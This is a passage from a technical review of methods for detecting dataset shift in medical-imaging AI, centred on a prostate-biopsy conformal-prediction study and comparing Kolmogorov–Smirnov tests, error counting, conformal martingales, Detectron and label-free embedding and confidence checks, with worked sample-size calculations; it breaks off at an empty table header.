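The laboratory may be part of the reason. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the later protocol from the same group, lists 146 unusual prostate slides from Karolinska University Hospital. Several of its counts match those in the rare-tissue set, including 13 foamy gland cancers and six cores with Cowper's glands. If these are the same slides, many of the flagged cores came from a laboratory that had supplied no training data, and their difficulty was not due to unfamiliar tissue alone.

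### The same slides on two scanners

The clearest evidence of a scanner effect comes from 449 slides that Olsson and colleagues digitized on both the Aperio and the Hamamatsu scanner. They trained one version of the model on 2,152 Aperio images only and tested it on the Hamamatsu scans of the 449 slides. They trained another version on 4,078 Hamamatsu images only and tested it on the Aperio scans of the same slides.

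The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected validity when the scanner was new to the model. In that case, the Aperio-trained model's prediction sets missed the true label more often than the tolerated rate at every confidence level. On the same slides, the test found no significant departure from validity when the training and test images came from the same scanner.

That control matters because the 449 slides were an unusual selection, with only 20% benign compared with 56% of the main calibration set. The matched and mismatched tests had the same patients, stain, grader and share of benign cores, so none of these factors can explain why only the mismatched test failed.

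The scanner may not have been the only variable to change, although Olsson and colleagues state that it was. According to the protocol, the Hamamatsu scanner digitized STHLM3 slides between July and November 2014, and the Aperio scanner did so between September 2017 and June 2019. The two scans of a slide would then be nearly three years apart or more, long enough for some fading. The pixel sizes also differed, at 0.45 and 0.50 µm, but that is a scanner difference a laboratory would want to detect.

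### Two other hospitals

Olsson and colleagues tested the main model, which was trained on slides from both scanners, on slides from the two external hospitals. Its predictions were not valid at either hospital. Karolinska University Hospital prepared and scanned its own 330 slides, but Lars Egevad, who had graded the training slides, also graded these. Stavanger prepared, scanned and graded its own slides.

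The protocol appears to describe the same collections. If so, both hospitals used newer Hamamatsu models, the NanoZoomer S360 at Karolinska and the S60 at Stavanger. One of the two training scanners was also a Hamamatsu, so the shift occurred even though the training data included a scanner from the same manufacturer.

Since laboratory and scanner changed together in both places, the study cannot show how much each contributed. The patients also differed, as the training slides came from a screening trial and the slides from these two places came from routine hospital work.

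These results don't show that a new laboratory (10 observations) is much easier to detect than a new scanner (49). The 49 comes from a model trained on one scanner and far fewer images than the main model, which produced the 10 and 12. The scanners being compared were also different. The difference between 12 observations at Stavanger and 10 at Karolinska also doesn't show that a change of graders makes a shift harder to detect.

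### How random draws produced the three numbers

No laboratory actually watched 10 biopsies arrive and then raised an alarm. Olsson and colleagues already had all the cases from each set, and they estimated how often a smaller sample would have been enough. The procedure for the 330 Karolinska slides works like this:

1. Draw a few predictions at random, say five.
2. Compare them with the calibration set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and count an alarm if P is below 0.05.
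3. Repeat the draw many times. The share of draws that raise an alarm is the estimated power for five observations.
4. Do the same with larger samples until the power is high enough.

The main text does not define "high enough". Researchers often aim for 80% power, but 10 could also be the number of observations at which half of the draws raised an alarm. For many simple tests, going from 50% to 80% power takes about twice as many observations. If the scanner result of 49 meant 50% power, a laboratory might need about 100 to detect the same shift 80% of the time.

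The text also doesn't specify which of the two scanner experiments produced the 49-observation result. It was probably the one with the model trained on Aperio images, since the main figure shows that model.

Each number of cases applies to a shift of the size found in that dataset. With 10 new cases, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.43 between the curves, so the Karolinska shift must have been very large if 10 cases were usually enough. A hospital whose slides differ less from the training data would need more cases to detect the shift.

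### Did the test use the true diagnoses?

It is unclear whether "10 observations" means scans alone or scans with a pathologist's diagnosis, which matters to a laboratory planning such a check. The study's validity plots use diagnoses, because they show how often the true label was missing from the prediction set. Olsson and colleagues also say that they used the validity property to detect differences. But they describe the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a comparison of "the distribution of the predictions" in the calibration and test sets. Taken literally, that could mean the model's raw probabilities, which are available without a diagnosis.

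If the test did use raw probabilities, a different share of benign cores could be enough to raise an alarm. A nearly perfect model gives benign cores cancer probabilities near 0 and cancers probabilities near 1, so the cumulative curve rises to the benign share near 0, stays almost flat, and rises again near 1. The largest gap between two sets' curves will therefore be about the difference in their benign shares, even if benign tissue and cancer look the same in both.

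| Test set | Gap from the benign share alone | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.36 | About 0.2 with 49 observations |
| Karolinska | 0.24 | 0.43 with 10 observations |
| Stavanger | 0.14 | 0.40 with 12 observations |

Under this reading, the benign share could easily explain the alarm in the scanner set, but not the rapid detection at the two hospitals.

The matched-scanner control is evidence against that reading. The same 449 slides, still only 20% benign, passed the test when the scanner was familiar. With that many slides, the test should detect a gap of roughly 0.1, so it is very unlikely to have missed one of 0.36. Most likely, the researchers tested the p-values of the true labels, which changes in the benign share don't affect when the predictor is class-wise. It is also possible that the calibration sets for the two single-scanner models happened to contain very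 few benign cores too, but the main text does not give their composition.

Readers can settle this point using the study's code, which is public in the repository *heolss/Conformal_analyses*. The repository also includes demonstration data and is meant to let others reproduce the study's main tables and figures. The full patient data are not public.

### What else could have raised the alarm?

If the test did use true-label p-values, two other differences between the hospitals still need checking.

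One is the mix of grades, because the predictor treated all cancers as one class. ISUP grade 1 made up 48% of the calibration cancers, 29% of those at Karolinska and 57% of those at Stavanger. From the full grade counts, we can work out the largest effect that reweighting the grades could have on the overall curve. It is about 0.16 at Karolinska and 0.04 at Stavanger, far below the gaps of about 0.4 that 10 or 12 observations would need. At Karolinska the effect may even have been in the opposite direction, because low-grade cancers tend to be harder to tell from benign tissue and there were fewer of them. (The counts say nothing about the size of the tumours within a grade, which could also differ.)

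The other is the graders. According to the protocol, 14 pathologists graded the Stavanger collection, one per slide. They may well draw the line between grades 2 and 3 differently from Egevad, but the plots and the three numbers concern cancer detection, where all five grades count as cancer. Only disagreement about whether a core contains cancer could matter. If that affected 2% of cores, the error rate Olsson and colleagues cite for pathologists, it could move the curve by at most 0.02.

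The change in graders is therefore a weaker objection to the Stavanger result than it first appears. The change in image appearance, whether from the laboratory or the scanner, remains the most plausible main cause at both hospitals. But the same reasoning means the study does not show how many cases are needed to notice that the grades have become unreliable, and many differences between scanners show up in the grades.

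### Did the alarm mean more wrong diagnoses?

Olsson and colleagues conclude that the method detected differences that led to worse predictive performance. But in the main text they give no AUC and no count of wrong diagnoses for the scanner, Karolinska or Stavanger sets. Their evidence of worse performance is the curve, which can move a long way without any diagnosis changing.

This is because a conformal p-value depends on rank. Suppose the model gives 90% of calibration cancers a cancer probability above 0.97, and gives ten cancers from a new laboratory a probability of 0.97 each. Each of the ten has a p-value of about 0.1, so the curve reaches 1 where the diagonal is at 0.1. The test raises an alarm even though the model has correctly identified all ten cancers with high confidence.

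A model as accurate as this one gives most cores a probability close to 0 or 1, so small changes near the extremes can produce large changes in rank. Some of the shift that Olsson and colleagues detected may have been harmless changes of this kind. In the scanner experiment, some of it was probably harmful, because the Aperio-trained model's error rate exceeded the tolerated rate even at high confidence, where a missed label often means a confident wrong answer. We can't tell from the three sample sizes how many extra cancers a clinic would have missed.

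### Ten biopsies are not ten patients

The calibration set averaged almost seven biopsy cores per man. Cores from one man tend to have similar scores, so they carry less information than the same number of cores from different men.

The random draws partly hide this problem because ten cores drawn from a collection of 330 will usually come from several men. In routine work, a man's cores often reach the laboratory together, so if a hospital takes 12 per patient, a sample of 10 could come from a single prostate. If that man has an unusual tumour, all ten p-values may be low even though neither the laboratory nor the scanner has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which treats the cores as independent, would then raise false alarms more often than its nominal 5%. A laboratory could avoid this by taking one core per man, but it would then need ten patients for ten observations.

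*PathoSafe* (2026), a study of microscope images, calibrated an error guarantee on individual cells as if they were independent, although the cells came in groups. When the researchers divided the data again and kept related cells in the same part, the guarantee held in only 20% of the divisions. That figure doesn't carry over to the prostate study, which had different tasks and a different guarantee, but treating related samples as independent would be a mistake there too.

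### Was the Stavanger test prospective?

Olsson and colleagues describe the Stavanger set as "prospective validation of the conformal predictor" in a figure caption, but they list the lack of prospective validation as a limitation in their discussion. In a prospective study, researchers would normally fix the model and the alarm rule first, then collect cases as they arrive.

The contradiction may have arisen because the Stavanger data were added to the study late. The methods section lists only the baseline, scanner and Karolinska sets for the random draws, and the discussion still states that one pathologist graded all the biopsies. *Personalized prostate cancer management* (Olsson, 2023), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, lists the paper's authors without the two from Stavanger. Perhaps "prospective" meant that the team had finished the predictor before seeing these slides.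 Stavanger would then still be a useful test, because nobody could have adjusted the predictor to suit it. But it would not show how the check performs in daily use, when cases arrive in order and diagnoses come later, so the limitation in the discussion is the safer description.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

No other group appears to have published a replication of the detection experiment, with similar networks or with foundation models, though later studies have tested parts of the idea.

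Several studies test whether prediction sets are valid. *Validation of Conformal Prediction in Cervical Atypia Classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2025) examines them for cervical cancer screening. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) covers foundation models for several kinds of medical images, including tissue slides. The sets always contained the true label at least as often as promised, and more accurate models tended to produce smaller sets. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) combines foundation-model embeddings with other data about tumours. Its sets mostly met or exceeded a 95% target, but at a target of 80%, two models fell short by about one percentage point on one breast cancer task. These results suggest that conformal prediction works with newer networks, but a method that is valid on familiar data can still need hundreds of cases to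 reveal a new scanner.

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that combines conformal prediction with a separate score for flagging slides outside the model's scope. The score rises with the model's average uncertainty across a slide's patches and can be calculated without a diagnosis. On an assembled mixture of suitable and unsuitable lung slides, the best version separated the two with an AUC of 0.960. Because the score is calculated for one slide at a time, it is closer to the rare-tissue test of Olsson and colleagues than to their work with 49, 10 and 12 observations.

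The nearest parallel to their validity test comes from outside pathology. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* (2025) studies software that identifies cell types from each cell's active genes. The researchers checked whether conformal p-values from an anomaly detector were evenly spread. In one collection of healthy lung cells, most of the distribution was flat, but it had a modest excess of low p-values even without any foreign cell types, which the researchers attribute to small technical or biological differences between the collections. However, their p-values measure only how unusual a cell is, not how well its true label fits.

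In Karolinska Institutet's *Thesis examines trustworthy AI in prostate cancer pathology in the clinic* (2026), doctoral student Xiaoyi Ji reports that prostate pathology models can still behave differently with images from another hospital, device or period. Larger and more varied training data helped only partly.

The group's newer data would suit a replication. The group now uses the Karolinska and Stavanger slides to develop and tune the successor model, so they can no longer test it externally. But according to the protocol, the group has set aside 11 other collections from laboratories and scanners not represented in the model's development data, and plans to evaluate ways of flagging outlier cases automatically. In seven of these collections, Egevad has regraded between 41 and 72 slides. A team could use the regraded slides to test whether about 50 diagnoses are enough to detect a shift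 at a new hospital when the grader stays the same.

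## When are a few dozen cases enough, and when are they not?

Fifty diagnoses from a new hospital are enough to detect some shifts but far too few for others. The number needed depends on the size of the shift, the test used, how many patients the cases come from and how often the laboratory checks for shift.

### The smallest gap a sample can reveal

The limit for the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shrinks as cases accumulate. With a calibration set of 837 biopsies, like the main one of Olsson and colleagues, the approximate limits are:

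| New cases | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.40 |
| 49 | 0.20 |
| 240 | 0.10 |
| 6,400 | 0.05 |

Going from a gap of 0.20 to one of 0.10 takes about five times as many cases. Going from 0.10 to 0.05 takes about 27 times as many, because the random error of the calibration set itself then dominates. (The 49 observations in the scanner experiment belong to a separately trained model with its own calibration set. If that set was only a quarter as large, the limit for 49 cases would be about 0.22.)

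These limits apply to the gap in the sample, which varies by chance around the true gap. If the true gap is exactly at the limit, the test raises an alarm in roughly half of samples or more. A true gap of about 0.57 with 10 cases, or about 0.26 with 49, is enough to raise an alarm in at least 80% of samples.

Both are large shifts. A laboratory would certainly want to know if the share of prediction sets that miss the true label rose from a tolerated 2% to 10%, but that rise moves the curve by only 0.08 at the corresponding point. Ten cases will rarely reveal the change unless the curve has moved much further elsewhere.

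### Counting wrong diagnoses

A laboratory could instead count the model's errors. If the old error rate was 2% and the laboratory accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, one error in ten cases isn't enough to raise an alarm, because a model with a 2% error rate makes at least one error in 18% of such samples. It makes two or more in only 1.6% of them, so two errors are enough. With 49 cases, the laboratory needs to see four errors.

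If the error rate has risen from 2% to 10%, the chance of reaching those numbers is 26% with 10 cases and 74% with 49. Detecting this rise with 80% power requires 54 cases, so a few dozen are about enough to notice a fivefold rise in errors. If the rate has only doubled, to 4%, 80% power requires more than 400 cases.

Counting errors ignores much of the information in the model's scores. A cancer given a probability of 0.51 counts as correct, just like one given 0.99. If a new scanner lowers the probability for most cancers from 0.99 to 0.70, the number of errors may not change, but almost every conformal p-value will.

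An invented shift gives an idea of how much this matters. Without a shift, a share t of the true-label p-values lies at or below t. Suppose that after a change of scanner the share is t^0.589. At a tolerated error rate of 2%, the actual rate is then 10%, as before, but the p-values have also moved in the rest of the range, and their median has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31. Fisher's test combines all of them:

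| Test at a 5% false-alarm rate | Power with 10 cases | Power with 49 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Count the errors | 26% | 74% |
| Fisher's test on all p-values | 55% | 98% |

These figures do not account for the shared calibration set, which matters little with so few new cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also uses graded scores, but it responds only to the largest gap, which is 0.19 here, so it would detect this shift less often than Fisher's test. The gain also depends on the kind of shift. If the new scanner ruined a few images and left the others unchanged, the p-values of the unchanged images would add no information.

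The test's power also depends on the choice of score. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, point out that common conformal scores do not guarantee power against every change in the relation between input and label. They use a score designed to separate the old relation from the new one, but a laboratory would have to estimate it from labelled cases from before and after the change.

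### What ten correct answers prove

Silence from a test with low power is weak evidence. A model that is wrong in 10% of cases still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. More generally, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, the highest error rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. This gives 26% for 10 cases and 6% for 49. A single error in 49 cases raises the limit to about 9%. To rule out an error rate above 2%, a laboratory would need 149 cases without any error.

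The limits are wider for missed cancers, because only cores that contain cancer count. At Stavanger, 29% of cores contained cancer, so 49 cores would include about 14 with cancer. Even if the model found all 14, it could be missing up to 19% of cancers.

### Detecting a shift or measuring accuracy?

A few dozen cases can be enough to detect a large shift, because the result only has to be yes or no. Estimating how well the model now performs takes more. Five errors in 49 cases are enough to conclude that the error rate is above 2%, but the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The model could be nearly as good as before or wrong in more than a fifth of cases.

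For external validation, which measures a finished model's performance on data from elsewhere, a long-standing rule of thumb asks for at least 100 cases with the disease and 100 without it. At Stavanger's share of cancers, that means about 340 cores. Newer guidance replaces the fixed number with a calculation. The researcher decides how precise each measure of performance must be, including probability calibration as well as the AUC, works out the sample size for each and takes the largest. For a simple proportion p and a margin of error d, the number is

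n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

If a model probably finds 95% of cancers, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 73 cancers, or about 250 cores if the share containing cancer is the same as at Stavanger. Measuring it to within 2 points takes 456 cancers. Ten cases that reveal a gross shift are a good reason to start a validation study, but they are too few to replace one.

### Several cores from one man

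All the figures so far treat the cases as independent, which several cores from one man are not. If each man supplies m cores, and the scores of two cores from one man have correlation ρ, the usual approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With six biopsies per man and a correlation of 0.3 between biopsies from the same man, 49 biopsies are equivalent to 49/2.5, or about 20, independent ones. The correlation is an assumption. The equivalent number would be 49 if the correlation were 0 and about eight, the number of men, if it were 1.

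With an effective sample size of 20, finding no errors in 49 biopsies is consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%, rather than 6%. Clustering also makes false alarms more likely. The calibration set is clustered too, with 837 biopsies from 123 men, and at the same correlation it would be equivalent to about 300 independent cases. The correct limit for the gap would then be about 0.32. A laboratory that used the ordinary limit of 0.20 would get a false alarm in roughly 45% of such samples, if the correlation is similar across the whole range of scores.

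A laboratory can keep all the cores, rather than one per man, and find the limit by simulation. It repeatedly draws men at random from its old cases and includes all of each man's cores, with about as many men and cores as in the new sample. It then sets the limit so that only 5% of these draws exceed it.

### Checking every week

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to each test, so if a laboratory tests a fresh batch of cases every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is the same if 20 hospitals are tested once each.

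A laboratory might prefer to add each new case to the old ones and test the growing sample again. Because these tests share cases, 20 of them produce fewer false alarms than 20 independent tests, but still more than a single test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated testing with a series of zeros and ones whose true mean was 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound for the mean, which should exceed the true mean in only 10% of samples. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as new data arrived, it soon had exceeded the true mean at least once in more than 10% of the series.

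A simple correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk equally among the planned looks. With 20 looks, each gets 0.25%, which raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit for 49 cases from 0.20 to 0.27. But a deployed model has no planned last look. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined two ways to divide the risk over an endless series of looks. One halves the risk allowed at each look, so with an overall risk of 5%, the 20th look is allowed a false-alarm risk of about 1 in 20 million. Under this rule, their bound did not get tighter as data accumulated. The other rule shrinks the allowed risk more slowly, to about 1 in 13,000 at the 20th look, but it still reduces power. Both rules are stricter than necessary because they don't account for how much successive looks have in common.

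### Betting that something has changed

A conformal martingale is a test designed for continuous checking. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The laboratory starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on every new p-value before seeing it. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, multiply the money in a bet by

1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low p-values, 1 for a bet on high ones and 0 for no bet. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. A large capital is therefore evidence of a shift. The chance that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the game lasts, so an alarm at 100 keeps the risk of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less.

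The ten invented p-values from the earlier validity plot can serve as an example. With ε = −1, the multiplier is 1.5 − p:

| p-value | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.2 |
| 0.07 | 1.43 | 3.1 |
| 0.11 | 1.39 | 4.3 |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | 5.8 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 7.5 |
| 0.24 | 1.26 | 9.5 |
| 0.29 | 1.21 | 11.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 10.9 |
| 0.81 | 0.69 | 7.5 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on these ten cases at the 5% level, but the martingale did not, because its capital did not reach even 20, the threshold that limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The threshold is this high because the martingale can be checked after every case. No single bet of this kind can multiply the capital by more than 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 cases, however extreme the shift.

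Nobody knows in advance whether the p-values will fall or rise, so Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally among the three values of ε. Before each new case, they pool 1% of the capital and divide it equally again. *Betting on Moments* (2026) proposes new betting rules.

Unlike Olsson and colleagues, Vovk and colleagues add each new case to the comparison set used to compute the next p-value. This makes the p-values independent when nothing has changed. But after a shift, the comparison set gradually fills with the new kind of case, so later cases look less unusual and the capital can stop growing.

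They tested the method on a model that predicts the quality of wine from laboratory measurements. The model was trained on white wines, and the test data switched to reds after 1,000 more whites. With the alarm set at 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the score and the model. For one neural network, the delay was 55 wines when the score kept the sign of the prediction error and 88 when it kept only the size. For another type of model, dropping the sign raised the delay from 156 to 720. The shortest delay came from a score that ignored the labels and measured only how unusual a wine was, so an alarm from that score doesn't show that the predictions had become worse.

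After a long period without a shift, the test takes longer to detect one. The capital tends to shrink during that period, and if it has fallen to 0.01, it must grow 10,000-fold to reach 100. CUSUM addresses this by measuring growth since the capital's lowest point instead of since the start, but it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a CUSUM threshold of 10,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 cases on average.

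Clustered biopsies are a problem here too, because a single unusual prostate could set off the alarm. Twelve cores from one man, all with p-values near zero, would multiply a bet on low p-values by about 130.

#### Does betting on graded scores beat tracking errors?

Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer to track errors directly, because a conformal martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change. Their test computes an upper confidence bound for the old error rate and a lower bound for the new one that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound for the new rate exceeds the upper bound for the old rate by a margin the user chooses, for example 5 percentage points. In their simulations, 1,000 labelled cases from the original setting still left the old error rate uncertain by about 2.5 points.

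*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on three tabular datasets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed. With the risk of ever raising a false alarm held at 1%, conformal martingales needed 115 to 192 cases on average to detect the change, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied to the errors of prediction sets, needed 475 to 813.

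Graded scores explain only part of that difference, because the error-tracking method also needs a separate set of labelled cases and uses more cautious bounds. When Prinster and colleagues instead allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, the delays were 102 to 157 cases for the martingales and 111 to 193 for error tracking. The two were practically equal on one of the three datasets, which covered bicycle rentals.

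WATCH is designed to ignore harmless changes. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone. If this martingale detects a change, WATCH starts to weight the old cases by their resemblance to the new ones, and it raises the main alarm only if the weighted p-values still look abnormal. If the main alarm comes without a detected change in the inputs, the relation between input and label has probably shifted. In a test on photographs, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm over slight changes in brightness, while WATCH did so only when the changes were severe and affected most of the images.

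### A test that tries to disagree

All of these delays exceed 10 cases by a wide margin. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron specifically for small samples. It needs no new diagnoses and works in four steps:

1. Take the deployed model and a small sample of new cases, say ten.
2. Train up to five further models that must agree with the deployed model on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new cases.
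3. Do the same with ten unseen cases from the original setting, and repeat this 100 times with different cases.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new cases exceeds that in 95% of the repetitions.

If the new cases resemble the training data, a model can hardly disagree on them without also getting familiar cases wrong. If they are unfamiliar, the training data leave the answer open and disagreement is easy. A second version of the test compares how undecided the models are as a group, and it was usually at least as powerful. At a 5% false-alarm rate it detected these shifts:

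| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node images from several hospitals (Camelyon17) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records from different health systems | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Newly collected everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 35% | 56% | 92% |

Each figure comes from 100 random samples, so a result of 100% is compatible with a true power of 97%. Ten cases were nearly always enough to detect one shift but usually too few for the other two. For comparison, applying Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to a model's outputs detected the Camelyon17 shift in only 16% of samples of 10 and in 87% of samples of 50. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), which builds on Detectron, also rates Detectron as the strongest method with fewer than 100 samples.

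The result for lymph nodes is encouraging for pathology, but Camelyon17 benchmarks usually consist of small patches, so ten images may come from fewer than ten patients. All three shifts also lowered the original models' accuracy, so these experiments don't show how often Detectron flags a harmless shift. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron is highly sensitive and could keep a model out of hospitals where it would be useful. It also requires the training data and the ability to train new versions of the model, which a hospital that buys a finished product rarely has.

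### Should monitoring be a formal test?

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with hypothesis tests that have stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose two separate tests, one to detect whether the data have changed and another to detect whether performance has dropped by more than a margin set in advance on clinical grounds.

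This separation would have helped in the prostate study, where an alarm showed that the p-values had changed but not how many more diagnoses were wrong. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the second test needs new reference diagnoses, which are slow and costly to obtain, and suggest labelling the most informative cases.

Their objections to conformal monitoring are less convincing. They rightly say that exchangeability rarely holds in hospitals, where cases from one site or period are correlated. But the tests they recommend also assume independent cases within each period, so six cores from one man would make the results of those tests misleading too. Their second objection is that conformal methods react only after performance has degraded. This can be true of checks on prediction-set size, but true-label p-values can change before any diagnosis does. Their objection that an alarm does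 not reveal the kind of shift is fair for the basic method, and WATCH only partly answers it.

Their second test assumes that performance has not dropped by more than the margin unless the data show otherwise. Ten cases will seldom provide enough evidence of a drop, so a laboratory could mistake a lack of data for a stable model. To show that a model is still good enough, the laboratory has to start from the opposite assumption. With 49 independent cases, it could claim an error rate below 10% at 95% confidence if it found at most one error. A model whose true error rate was still 2% would pass that test 74% of the time. To claim a rate below 4%, the laboratory would need 74 cases without an error, which the same model would achieve only 22% of the time.

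## Can a harmful shift be found without new diagnoses?

Every reference diagnosis takes a pathologist's time, but scanned images and model outputs accumulate without extra work. Label-free monitoring checks these images and outputs for changes. Detectron does this by training new models, while simpler tests compare the images or outputs directly.

No label-free test can detect every harmful shift. If pathologists at a new hospital draw the line between two grades differently, the images and the model's outputs may look the same as before while more of its answers are wrong by local standards. A label-free test can show that something has changed, but linking the change to errors requires a further assumption.

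### How the tests work

#### Distance between embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures whether images resemble others in their own group more than they resemble images in the other group. A formula called a kernel turns the distance between two embeddings, z and z′, into a similarity between 0 and 1. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use

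k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ)

where σ is the median distance among all the images. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In an invented example, each embedding is a single number and σ is 1. Two old images lie at 0 and 1, and two new ones at 2 and 3. The similarity within each group is 0.607 and the average similarity between the groups is 0.222, so MMD² = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

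To check whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between them many times and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original. Four images form two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value here can't be lower than 1/3, even though the groups don't overlap. Images from one patient have to stay together in the shuffle, or their similarity will cause false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore moved all four mammograms of an examination as a unit.

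#### A classifier for old and new images

Another test is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then try it on images it has not seen. If the groups don't differ, the classifier can only guess. With ten old and ten new test images, it would have to sort at least 15 of the 20 correctly for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, because guessing would do that well about 2% of the time.

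*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) uses a finer measure, the difference between the classifier's average raw outputs for the two groups. This takes into account how sure the classifier was. The classifier needs no diagnoses, but it needs enough images from the new setting to learn from.

#### The model's own outputs

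A laboratory can also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the deployed model's scores from before and after a possible change. If the model distinguishes several diagnoses, the laboratory runs one test per diagnosis and divides the 5% false-alarm risk among the tests. This method uses only the scores, unlike the conformal test in the earlier sections, which needs the p-value of each true label.

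A more specific measure is confidence. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, define it for a model with two possible answers as

C = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. C is 0 if every prediction is 0.5, and 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. In the earlier invented example, where a new scanner multiplied every score by 0.6, C falls from 0.52 to 0.44, so confidence gives a warning that the AUC did not. Guan and Zhou's second version, based on entropy, gave similar results in their experiment.

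### Two large shifts, one loss of accuracy

Guan and Zhou tested these signals on Camelyon17, the collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million captioned pathology images but not on Camelyon17, and left it unchanged throughout. The model compares each patch with a written description of tumour and one of normal tissue, then turns the similarities into probabilities.

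Three hospitals that used the same scanner model supplied 33,560 reference patches. The other two hospitals, one with a Hamamatsu scanner and one with a Philips, served as the new settings. From each, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half with tumour and half without.

A raw distance between embeddings is hard to interpret, so Guan and Zhou also drew 20 batches from the reference hospitals and measured how far these lay from the full reference set. They report the distances for the new hospitals as multiples of this baseline. Besides MMD, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other, and the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the ordinary spread of the data.

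| | Hamamatsu hospital | Philips hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | About 25 times baseline | About 25 times baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times baseline | About 270 times baseline |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence, C | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

All the distance measures gave a clear alarm at both hospitals, but only one hospital had a problem. The Mahalanobis distance was even larger at the hospital where the model did slightly better. A classifier could also tell the new images from the reference images almost perfectly. Foundation-model embeddings usually reveal which hospital an image came from, so in pathology an embedding alarm is almost certain at a new hospital.

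Confidence was more useful. At the Hamamatsu hospital, the scores for tumour and normal tissue moved towards 0.5 and overlapped, while at the Philips hospital they stayed well apart.

However, this comparison contains only two new hospitals. Each hospital's 20 batches contain 100,000 patches in total, more than the hospital supplied, so some patches must appear in more than one batch, and the batches are not 20 separate tests. A signal that rose or fell at random would match the direction of the change in AUC at both hospitals one time in four.

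The batches are also far larger than the samples of 49, 10 and 12 biopsies in the prostate study. The baseline reflects random variation, which shrinks as a batch grows. The random error of an average is ten times larger with 50 patches than with 5,000, so a distance of 25 times baseline with 5,000 patches might be only two or three times baseline with 50. Checks based on confidence also need many cases. Assuming C varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.3, a laboratory would need about 280 independent cases to detect a fall of 0.05 with 80% power, even if it knew the old average exactly.

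Finally, a hospital doesn't supply equal numbers of tumour and normal samples. Suppose a prostate model averages 0.95 confidence on benign cores and 0.80 on cancers. If the share of benign cores drops from 54% to 20%, overall confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.83. This is about the same fall as at the Hamamatsu hospital, but the model is as accurate as before on both.

### How many images does an alarm take?

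Larger studies of eye screening and chest X-rays give a better idea of how many cases are needed. Koch and colleagues used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), then simulated shifts by restricting the new images to one kind of patient or image.

The table gives the share of simulated shifts that two tests detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The MMD test used a kernel trained to separate old from new images. Both tests used 1,000 training images from each setting, in addition to the number of test images given in the column headings.

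| New images | Test | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
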